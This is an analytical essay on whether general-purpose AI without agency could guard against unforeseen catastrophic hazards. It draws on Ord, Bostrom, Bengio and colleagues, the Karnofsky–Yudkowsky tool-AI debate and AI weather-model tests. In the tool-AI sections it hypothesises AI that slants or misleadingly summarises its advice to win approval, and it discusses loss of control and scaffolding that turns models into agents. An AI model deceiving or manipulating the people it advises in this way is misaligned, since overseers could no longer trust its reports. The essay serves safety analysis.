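# Whether general-purpose AI without agency can protect against unforeseen hazards

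## Unforeseen hazards and the argument for superintelligence

Artificial intelligence might help protect people from large-scale dangers that nobody has foreseen, but writers on the subject disagree about what sort of AI that would take. Some argue that it requires superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They usually picture a system that would also act by itself, detecting the danger, devising a defence and putting it in place.

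Foundation models are a less dramatic candidate, and they already exist. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, that people can apply to many tasks it was not specifically built for. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. The same model can explain a virology paper and write a program that simulates an epidemic. Scientists can use it as a research assistant or modelling tool while choosing the questions and making the decisions themselves.

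The middle path is the proposal to rely on general-purpose AI without agency. Such AI has broad knowledge and reasons well but, roughly speaking, does not pursue its own goals through its own actions. The alternatives are superintelligent agents and narrow tools, which do a single job such as predicting protein shapes.

### New instances and unknown kinds

A novel hazard is a large-scale danger for which nobody has prepared a specific defence. It can be a new instance of a familiar kind, as Covid-19 was. The virus was new in 2019 and there was no vaccine, but virologists already knew about coronaviruses, including SARS. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described a technique that reads all the genetic material in a sample and matches it against databases of known organisms. He said that if the technique had been available in China in 2019,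 doctors would have known they faced a novel pathogen whose closest match was SARS.

A novel hazard can also be of a kind that nobody has thought of. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 and liked them because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. A careful safety committee in 1935 would have tested the gases for flammability and toxicity and approved them.

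The difference matters because a defence can be general without being intelligent. Besides genetic sequencing, Ord recommended better air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet lamps, which work against a wide range of pathogens, including new ones. A society can therefore prepare for the next respiratory virus without knowing what it will be. Such equipment would not have helped with the ozone layer, because somebody first had to realise that a gas that is harmless at ground level could do damage twenty kilometres up.

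### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimate of the risk from unforeseen dangers is in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that various hazards would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through unrecoverable collapse or tyranny.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
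|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

The row of "other" risks covers dangers that people have already foreseen. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post, lists what Ord included: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes that a spacecraft brings back from another planet, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. Only his 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks covers unknown kinds of danger. On Ord's figures, these are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

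Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the unforeseen risks anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 90. The forum post objects that even this range is surprisingly precise, and that the uncertainty may span orders of magnitude. The objection seems right, especially for unforeseen risks. Researchers can estimate asteroid risk by counting craters and computing orbits, but a danger nobody has thought of leaves them no record to study and no mechanism to model. Ord's figure is therefore one well-informed person's judgement that the list of known risks is incomplete in a way that matters.

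Ord has not revised this estimate in his published update. His 2024 talk revisited climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, but left out the unforeseen and "other" risks. He gave no new numbers for the four risks he did discuss. He thought that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, and "none of them have moved that far".

### The generality argument

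If nobody has foreseen a sizeable part of the danger, defences against the foreseen dangers will miss that part. The generality argument for superintelligence starts from this premise. Its parts are scattered over several works, and together they run as follows.

1. Some of the large dangers of the coming century are on nobody's list.
2. A defence built for a listed danger will often fail against an unlisted one.
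3. Protection therefore requires the ability to understand a danger of any sort and to work out a defence once it appears, which is to say general intelligence.
4. Human beings may not be clever or quick enough at this, so the general intelligence has to be superhuman.
5. The superintelligence then puts the defence into effect.

Understanding any kind of danger requires broad ability, and superhuman intelligence requires a higher degree of ability. Carrying out a defence also requires laboratories, factories, legal authority and sometimes police, which an AI does not gain just by being general or intelligent. Someone has to hand them over to the AI, or the AI has to take them. The argument for superintelligence usually omits this step, as the sources show.

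The fullest early version of the argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He expected superintelligence to remove nearly all the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, because it could deploy countermeasures. He thought it would also lower the risk from human technologies, including synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and others "as-yet unimagined". His reasons were that a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people do, recognise more readily when precautions were needed, and carry them out competently. Bostrom gives the last two reasons in the same sentence, although recognising the need for a precaution takes a broad intellect and carrying it out takes an agent.

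Bostrom is more explicit about wars, arms races and other failures of coordination. He wrote that superintelligence would end these, at least where it forms a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. That would take autonomy on the largest scale, which goes far beyond broad capability. But the same book also discusses "oracles", systems that answer questions while human reviewers choose whether and how to act on the answers. So even in Bostrom's scheme, superintelligence need not come with the power to act, and a reader who accepts everything he says about intellect can still ask who should do the deploying.

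*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by definition. It uses Bostrom's description of a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The paper argues that an aligned superintelligence, one whose aims fit human interests, would by definition not be a danger itself and, being superintelligent, would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. But that power doesn't follow from the definition, which is about intelligence. The definition does mention social skills, and a sufficiently persuasive adviser might get its way without controlling anything, but the protection would then come from people following good advice, which the middle path also offers.

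In the most recent source, the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help to coordinate efforts to avoid war, "counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers", and steer or stabilise developments that might otherwise go wrong. An adviser could do the first of these and perhaps much of the second. Countering and steering sound like the work of an agent, though "counter" could also describe a system that designs an antiviral drug for people to make and test. Bostrom declines to define superintelligence precisely, so it is unclear whether he means an agent.

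A further gap matters more for the middle path. These works mostly argue that a well-behaved superintelligence would be enough to protect humanity, but the generality argument needs the claim that nothing less would be enough. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* comes closest to this claim when it says that humanity on its own might not be competent enough to develop synthetic biology and nanotechnology safely, since these could one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. But it considers only humanity with a superintelligence and humanity with no help. It leaves out humanity with very capable AI that gives advice and takes no action of its own.

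Protection against unforeseen hazards need not come from AI. The forum post on Ord's estimates suggests that the best response to unforeseen risks may be better institutional decision-making and more research on which global problems deserve priority, since both make it easier to notice and handle many kinds of danger.

### Whether the argument is a reason to hurry

Bostrom's 2014 argument was about the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology, but not vice versa. Humanity would therefore face only the risk from superintelligence if it came first, but the risks from each technology in turn if it came last.

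The benefit of creating superintelligence first depends on the risk from creating it, *s*, and the risk from the other new technologies, *n*. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes *n*, so the chance of survival is 1 − *s*. If it comes last, the chance is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates *n* at about 8 per cent by combining Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks, which it treats as independent. (The paper calls the last group "unseen", but it is not, and unforeseen risks account for less than half of the 8 per cent.) With Ord's 10 per cent for *s*, the chance of survival is 90 per cent if superintelligence comes first and about 83 per cent if it comes last.

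The calculation assumes that creating superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. Bostrom himself thought this unlikely, and gave strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades, chiefly because researchers would have longer to learn how to control such a system. On the figures above, waiting becomes the better choice if it brings the AI risk down from 10 per cent to about 2, which is a large reduction. If non-agentic AI under human direction could halve the other risks in the meantime, from 8 per cent to 4, the AI risk would have to fall only to about 6 per cent. The inputs are far too rough to rely on, but they illustrate how even partial protection from non-agentic AI could lessen the fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting.

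*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds another of Bostrom's distinctions, between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the arrival of a new technology. The paper's rough guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. All the state risks together, including nuclear war and climate change, add only about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less than a year of research removes, so they give no reason to rush. Only the step risks from new technologies could, and even that is doubtful, according to the paper, because building superintelligence sooner leaves less time for the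 research that would make it safe. The paper instead favours slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Some new dangers will also arrive too early for a superintelligence to protect against them. Forethought's *Our research*, a list of papers from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes one on the "grand challenges" that very fast technological progress would bring, such as new weapons of mass destruction. Its thesis is that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI systems and should start to prepare now.

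Bostrom's 2026 paper favours more haste than his book did, but for a different reason. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between dangerous surgery and dying of his disease. In the simplest version of the model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and superintelligent medicine would give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, then launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The threshold is that high almost entirely because the model assumes a cure for ageing. The calculation doesn't include protection against unforeseen hazards, so it doesn't support the generality argument.

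The paper also counts only the interests of people who already exist. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the 2014 book, had already noted that this standpoint favours speed, because most people now alive will be dead in a century unless advanced technology saves them. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned a second analysis, of how to minimise existential risk, but left it for future work that might never get done. That analysis would matter most for deciding how best to guard humanity against unknown dangers.

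The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the paper on this ground. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that it substitutes a calculation of well-being for what people actually want. He thinks most people would flatly reject a gamble of this size in exchange for a very long life. Above all, he objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, when at least a solid majority of the world's population ought to agree before anyone takes such a step. This is a strong objection to launching a superintelligence on other people's behalf, but not to the claim that a superintelligence, once it existed and behaved well, would be good at countering new dangers.

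Bostrom accepts that some of the benefits of superintelligence can come without an agent, which bears directly on the middle path. He allows that a medical breakthrough could come from AI that falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or from specialised uses of a general system that has not been fully deployed. In that case, it could make sense to wait considerably longer before launching full AGI. He thinks this is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, and expects that AI just short of AGI would more likely make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons.

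### Three options and four claims

A society that wants AI to help protect it against novel hazards has three broad options.

Humanity can build superintelligent agents and give them the means to act. If the agents work as intended, they provide the strongest and fastest protection available. If they do not, they cause a catastrophe themselves, a danger Ord rated three times as high as all unforeseen risks combined.

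One option is to rely on narrow tools, which can be excellent at specific tasks. Ord notes that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins before DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold, which has since produced some 200 million. Such a tool is very useful to someone who already knows to look at a protein's structure, but it could not have alerted anyone in 1935 to the danger of refrigerants.

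Another option is to use general AI that is not an agent and leave the aims and actions to people, who would still use narrow tools wherever these fit. In his 2024 talk, Ord pointed out that language models are not inherently agents, although people will probably be able to make powerful agents out of them. He suggested that AI companies might first build non-agentic general AI and use it to work out safety measures for agents, or that governments might outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of non-agentic AI.

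For that last option to be a real alternative, four claims have to hold.

The first claim is that protecting against unforeseen hazards requires breadth. If a good set of narrow tools, together with filters and sequencing machines, would do nearly as well, then general AI adds risk for little gain. The ozone case suggests that breadth matters most for dangers of an unknown kind, where the difficulty is connecting facts from fields that are seldom studied together. The claim also requires competence on problems unlike anything in the training data, which broad training does not guarantee.

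Breadth must also be separable from agency. The two come together in the generality argument, and nothing in it so far shows that they must. But investigating a new danger takes more than knowledge. It requires choosing an experiment, looking at the result and choosing again, and it is unclear whether a system can be very good at this without having something like goals.

People must also be able to decide and act in time. The international treaty on ozone-depleting gases came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's discovery. That delay was tolerable for ozone depletion but would not be for a fast-spreading pathogen. Good advice protects people only after someone with the authority and equipment acts on it, and human institutions are often slow to do so even when the advice is clear.

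Finally, the restriction has to last. If agents turn out to be more useful than systems that only advise, competing companies and governments will each have a reason to turn their foundation models into agents before their rivals do. A world that chose the middle path could then gradually abandon it without anyone deciding that it should.

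## What makes an AI system agentic

The middle path relies on AI that does not pursue its own goals through its own actions. This description distinguishes a pocket calculator from a robot soldier, but it doesn't classify most of the interesting systems. For example, it doesn't settle whether a chatbot has goals, or whether an assistant that writes and runs its own code for an hour is acting by itself. Testing the claim that AI can have breadth without agency requires a clearer definition of agency.

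### The three components

The most useful definition comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the rational agent of decision theory, which has beliefs (probabilities) and preferences (numbers called utilities) and takes whatever action has the highest expected utility. Real systems only approximate this, so the paper describes agency through three components, each a matter of degree. A system is highly agentic when it has a lot of all three.

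*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, which includes learning, memory and reasoning.

*Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, and so has no affordances however clever they are. Its other examples range from a weighing machine, which can only display a weight, to a chess-playing robot, which can move pieces on a board, to a language model with internet access, which can send emails, query databases and run code. Showing text to a person is also an affordance, since the person may act on it. Internet access is a large one, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

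*Goal-directedness* is a system's tendency to favour outputs because they bring about one state of the world instead of another. Bengio and colleagues describe it as breaking the symmetry between outcomes with a preference that does not follow from the facts. For example, the rules of chess do not make a win for White better than a win for Black, but a program playing White favours moves that lead to a win for White.

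Their contrasting example is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. A classifier might, for instance, estimate the probability that a mole in a photograph is cancerous. Its developers usually score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If the true chance of cancer is *p* and the program reports *q*, its average score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*. Training therefore pushes the program only towards the true probability. If the developers count the cancer cases double, the average score becomes 2*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A mole with an even chance of being cancerous then gets a reported probability of 67 per cent.

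Bengio and colleagues say that the second classifier has a preference and the first does not. Calling this a preference is a stretch, because the second classifier is biased towards one answer but does not favour a world with more or less cancer. The example still helps to show the distinction they want to draw, between systems whose output depends only on the evidence and systems whose output also depends on somebody's choice about what to value.

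They add that a goal needs a persistent state. Because a goal is an arbitrary choice, a system must keep a record of it to go on pursuing it. A sentence at the top of a chatbot's instructions can serve as this record, so it need not be stored deep inside the machine.

### What removing one component achieves

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three components before people can lose control of it in the ways they fear, so that eliminating any one of them would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A system with intelligence and goals but no affordances cannot affect anything. If it has intelligence and affordances but no goals, nothing makes it use those affordances in any particular direction. One with goals and affordances but only narrow intelligence, such as a self-driving car, may crash but will not outwit a government. (They do mention that several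 narrow systems might collude.)

The wording has since become more cautious. Fornasiere and colleagues work with Bengio at LawZero, a non-profit developing the non-agentic Scientist AI design. In their 2026 paper, they claim only that removing a component "substantially reduces the associated risks". This is easier to defend, because any useful system must have some affordances. An AI that helps against a novel hazard must at least give people information they may act on, and Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system sealed inside a test computer can influence its operators. Intelligence cannot be removed either, since the middle path needs broad intelligence. Goal-directedness is therefore the only component that the middle path could hope to remove almost entirely, assuming that training does not instil goals unnoticed.

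The developers of Scientist AI want to remove its goal-directedness and limit the affordances of its core to reporting probabilities. They restrict two components of agency in case one restriction fails. For example, a person would ask how likely a certain drug is to treat a certain disease and get a number, with an explanation on request.

The three-component claim is only about the risk of AI escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use a completely non-agentic system to design a bioweapon or write propaganda tailored to particular voters. In those cases, a human supplies both the goal and the means of acting.

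### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

The argument over whether AI has to be an agent dates back to at least 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worried about superintelligence. One of his objections, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

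Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can leave out the action wherever they can separate it from the calculation.

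A tool, as Karnofsky described it, has no aims of its own, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary mistake. Other people writing about question-answering AI at the time often pictured a system that had its own aims and that its makers hoped to contain. Karnofsky also considered the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it would treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, perhaps with a short list of harmless actions it may take, such as querying a search service. People could review particular steps less closely once experience had shown that those steps worked.

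Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought the phrase "just make suggestions" left out most of the engineering, though he did not claim that tools were impossible. A general-purpose version of Google Maps, he argued, would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan.

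Finding the plan is itself hard. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky compared the task to Rubik's Cube. Researchers took some thirty years to get from the puzzle to a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new algorithms to do it. A planner that outperforms humanity on such problems must be able to do original research and write its own code. So a tool in Karnofsky's sense may contain an extremely powerful problem-solver, and the tool's plan will depend on how that solver searches as well as on what the user asked for.

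He was more worried about how the program would explain its plans. Suppose the planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. In 2012 nobody could reliably predict from the sequence how the protein would fold, so people would have had to trust the answer or make the protein and determine its structure in a laboratory. AlphaFold has since made it much easier to check the folding, but not whether the protein cures anything. The obvious remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but the program then has to model the user, predict what each possible explanation would lead the user to believe, and choose among explanations on that basis. Selecting outputs for their effect on a person is goal-directedness, even if the program's only affordance is a screen.

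Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself. By the program's measure, this was an excellent answer because the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was correct.

*Superintelligence 16*, a guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a good partial answer to this. A program can search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if somebody followed it, or for the string of words that would produce the most paperclips if somebody read it. The plan search creates no pressure to persuade, because a plan can score well even if it sounds so awful that nobody would adopt it. The user might miss a harmful side effect, but the program has not picked the plan for its power to conceal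 one. The engineer Eric Drexler makes the same point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that developers can optimise advice for the results it would have if the client took it, without optimising it to make the client say yes. He adds that competition may favour appealing messages anyway.

This deals with the choice of plan, but the program still needs a standard for choosing the explanation. Karnofsky's idea of a tool still holds if that standard is accuracy, but Yudkowsky's problem returns if it is the reader's reaction. *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, describes a program that ranks plans by whether people agree with its summaries of them. Such a program could rank a plan to kill all humans highest by summarizing it as "cure all humans".

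They also disagreed about what software is usually like. Karnofsky thought that practically all of it worked as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a user's permission, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds. He was surely right about the software, though what engineers usually build is weak evidence of what they could build. The two kinds of system still differ in who carries out the plan, which depends mostly on which actions the program can take. Leaving that step to a person doesn't guarantee anything about how the program chooses the words on the screen.

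### Other ways to draw the line

*Superintelligence 15*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's four types of advanced AI. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom defines a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

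Only the tool is non-agentic by definition. An oracle might be a tool, or it might be a full agent whose makers allow it only to answer questions. Even an AI that did an ordinary office job without supervision would qualify as a sovereign. Later writers have grouped the types differently. For example, Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, treats oracles as a subtype of genies in its entry *Oracle*.

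Bostrom also noted that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle works much like a genie if someone keeps asking it what to do next and does what it says, and a genie works as an oracle if it is told only to answer questions. The types therefore differ in how people keep control, but hardly at all in what the systems could eventually achieve. The guide suggests that two scales underlie the types, goal-directedness and human oversight, and points out that a system can be low on both. Its example is a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books without supervision or an outcome it is trying to bring about, which would make it autonomous but not an agent.

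Drexler rejected the assumption that general intelligence requires a single system. He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. The collection as a whole is general because one of its services develops new ones. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up his question as what would happen if future AI looked "a lot like current AI, but better". In this picture, agents are one class of product among many, and they need not drive progress.

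Drexler's non-agentic system is a service with a bounded task, though he allows that one can describe an individual service as a small agent with a small aim. He adds that limiting the task does not mean limiting the knowledge, since a translator gets better by knowing more about the world and still only translates. That is encouraging for the middle path. But nobody can describe the task in advance when the kind of hazard is unknown. To foresee that refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, somebody would have had to commission a service to look for unexpected connections between refrigeration and the stratosphere, which is a very loosely bounded task. Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in collections of services need further study.

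In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses three properties that are similar to Bengio's but divided differently. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He sees the danger in systems that are high in all three, and proposes legal limits to keep developers from building them. Any other system can be "Tool AI".

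Aguirre's scheme splits what Bengio and colleagues call intelligence into generality and intelligence, and combines their affordances and goals into autonomy. The classifications sometimes differ. Aguirre counts a highly autonomous vehicle as acceptable Tool AI because it can do only one thing, whereas for Karnofsky it is plainly an agent. Aguirre also counts a highly intelligent general-purpose chatbot as a tool if it needs constant human oversight, whatever preferences its training gave it. The middle path covers only the part of Aguirre's Tool AI category where generality and intelligence are high and autonomy is low.

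### Hard cases

In an online discussion of Bengio and colleagues' paper, one critic attacked the chess example. Suppose developers train a network to rate chess moves by quality. As a classifier, it should have no goals. But a chess engine may be the same network with its outputs labelled "moves" instead of "ratings". If the difference lies in the label, the critic argued, then we learn little about a system from the fact that it can be described as non-agentic.

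The objection is partly right, since one extra line of code that plays the highest-rated move turns the rater into an engine. But the two differ in more than name. If the person reading the ratings always played the second move on the list, an accurate rater would still give the same ratings. A system trained to win games through this person would learn to list the best move second. What it tells people depends on what they will do with the information, which is the property that makes powerful agents hard to control. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests of this general sort, which intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. A system can therefore lack goals in fact, even though a user can quickly change that.

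A route planner and a self-driving car may use the same search to find the fastest way to the airport, but the planner only displays the route, while the car drives it. Karnofsky treats this as the whole difference between a tool and an agent. In the three-component scheme, the car has far greater affordances than the planner and pursues its destination through every detour, but its intelligence is too narrow for it to be much of a threat away from the road.

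A route planner can become more goal-directed without gaining new affordances if its makers change how it learns. A reader of *Superintelligence 16* imagined a service that gives drivers different routes to reduce congestion and improves itself by watching where they actually go. It still only shows routes on phones, but it now selects them for their effect on traffic, and it could learn to favor recommendations that work by exploiting drivers' habits.

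Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Bengio and colleagues regard the result as not goal-directed, because it is trained only to match the statistics of what people write. But people write with purposes, and the model imitates their writing. If the prompt describes a determined negotiator, the model will produce what such a negotiator would most likely say.

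Scaffolding is software that writes a goal at the top of the prompt, asks the model for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and asks again. The model's weights don't change, but the combination of model and scaffolding has a goal, a memory of it and a means of acting on it. Bengio and colleagues list this as a way in which a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. "Non-agentic" therefore has to describe the whole system that people run, not just the model inside it.

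*A chatbot trained on human approval.* After the prediction stage, companies usually have people compare the model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a standard way in which language models become goal-directed. Given two equally accurate answers, the tuned model tends to give the one a human judge would like better, so it no longer treats pleasing and displeasing the reader as equal outcomes.

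This goal is modest, since it concerns the next reply and need not involve any plan for the wider world. But *Tools versus agents* warned about it, and it matters for novel hazards because the truth about a new danger may be unwelcome. An official who hopes that an outbreak is nothing serious would be better served by a system whose answers don't depend on what he hopes. Such a chatbot is still a tool by Karnofsky's criterion, which is whether the program carries out its own plans, but it has a noticeable amount of the component that Bengio and colleagues most want to remove.

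Suppose an epidemiologist asks an AI system why a simulation keeps underestimating the number of cases. The system writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages, revises its hypothesis and runs another program. After an hour, it delivers a report. The system was strongly goal-directed during that hour because it chose every step that seemed to bring it closer to the answer, even though nothing happened outside the computer.

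Karnofsky's definition doesn't fit this case well. He assumed that a program could finish calculating before anyone acted on the result, but here the calculating itself consists of actions. In Bostrom's terms the assistant is a small genie, and in Drexler's it is a bounded service, limited in both task and time. Aguirre would ask how much oversight there was, and there was very little between the request and the report.

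What the assistant can do depends largely on the computer it uses, even if the model and the request are the same. On an offline machine with copies of the data, the worst it can readily do is waste an hour or produce a misleading report. With an internet connection and the epidemiologist's passwords, it can write to colleagues, alter shared records and order supplies.

### A strict and a loose reading

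These cases show that "non-agentic" has two reasonable meanings, and that people slide between them.

A system is non-agentic in the strict sense if it selects its outputs for their accuracy, without regard to their effects, and can do nothing except answer. Fornasiere and colleagues set this standard for the core of Scientist AI. It restricts both goal-directedness and affordances.

In the loose sense, a system is non-agentic if people set each task and nothing takes effect in the outside world until a person approves it. The system may have picked up preferences in training and may pursue the task energetically while it lasts. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. The loose definition restricts only the system's affordances, and it allows code to run on a closed computer, provided the system stops when the task is over.

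The loose reading covers systems that people already use and know to be helpful, but these systems offer less protection against slanted advice, because the person who decides relies on what the system has told them. The strict reading excludes systems with a motive to slant their advice. An advocate of the middle path cannot combine the usefulness of ordinary assistants with the safety case for Scientist AI, because these are different kinds of system.

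The table places some present kinds of system on the three components. The ratings are rough judgements.

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Non-agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | High in one domain | Shows a structure | Very low | Strictly |
| Ordinary route planner | High in one domain | Shows a route | Low | Strictly |
| Self-driving car | Moderate in one domain | Steers and brakes | High during the trip | No |
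| Text predictor without tuning or scaffolding | Broad | Shows text | Low, unless the prompt sets up a character with aims | Strictly, or nearly |
| Chatbot tuned on human approval | Broad and high | Shows text | Moderate | Loosely |
| Research assistant on a closed computer | Broad and high | Runs code there | High during the task | Loosely |
| Assistant with internet access and user accounts | Broad and high | Sends messages, changes records, runs code | High during the task | No |

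Most AI assistants of 2026 belong in the last three rows. Their developers tune them to follow instructions and to please the people who rate them, and often connect them to search engines, email and programming tools. A user can move an assistant up the table from "No" to "Loosely" by disconnecting the tools, but no higher, because this doesn't remove the preferences that tuning put into the model.

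Most systems that meet the strict standard today are narrow. An untuned text predictor is broad and comes close to meeting it, but is awkward to direct because it continues a document instead of doing what the user asks. Scientist AI is meant to meet the strict standard while being broad and highly intelligent, but in March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described it as work in progress. Scientists' experience with general-purpose assistants so far is therefore evidence about the loose version of the middle path, and only where the assistants' owners kept them from acting on the outside world.

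## How well AI models handle cases unlike their training data

Breadth is the main reason to prefer general AI to a collection of narrow tools. But an unforeseen hazard will be at least partly missing from any model's training data, so breadth helps only if the model still works on cases unlike those data. Researchers call this ability generalisation, and a model can be excellent at one of its several kinds and very poor at another.

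### Interpolation, transfer and explanation

A model interpolates when it handles a new case that falls within the range of the cases it has seen. Suppose a forecasting program has learned from a thousand storms of every strength. It can usually handle a new storm because its data include both stronger and weaker ones.

Transfer means applying what a model learned in one setting to another where the same mechanism is at work. A program whose training data includes violent storms only from the Pacific might still forecast one in the Atlantic. A broad model can also transfer what it learned between whole fields of study, for example by using laboratory chemistry to help predict what a gas will do in the stratosphere.

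Forming a new explanation is harder because the model has to propose a cause or law that its data do not contain, as Newton did when he proposed that the same force pulls apples to the ground and holds the Moon in its orbit.

A new respiratory virus mostly requires interpolation, with some transfer from related viruses. Molina and Rowland used transfer to identify the threat to the ozone layer, combining facts about light, chlorine and ozone that scientists had seldom considered together. They needed no new law of nature. If most unforeseen hazards are like this, a model can be very useful even if it can't devise new explanations as Newton did.

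### Storms stronger than any in the data

AI weather models allow unusually clean tests because they are non-agentic in the strict sense and their forecasts can be checked within days. They learn from about forty years of weather records, mostly without the equations of physics, to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state. The relevant test cases are what meteorologists call gray swans, extreme events that are physically possible but so rare that the records contain none.

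In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by withholding strong storms from a model's training data. They trained NVIDIA's FourCastNet on five versions of the global record for 1979 to 2015, five times on each version. They tested all 25 models on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest hurricane category.

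| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete record | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| All tropical storms of Categories 3 to 5 removed, also about a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Much better than with none anywhere; for 3 of the 13 storms there, similar to the complete record |
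| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Much better than with none anywhere |

The models failed because their training data included no strong tropical storms. A shortage of data cannot explain the failure, since removing a random quarter of the record did no harm. One example is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms predicted that the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, would fall below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for Category 5 in this study. The models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and never predicted a pressure below 980.

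These models did about as well as the others on everyday weather, on weaker storms and even on the paths of the strongest storms, so a forecaster would have had no warning of this problem. The usual scores average over conditions that are common in the data, so they hide the weakness that matters for a novel hazard.

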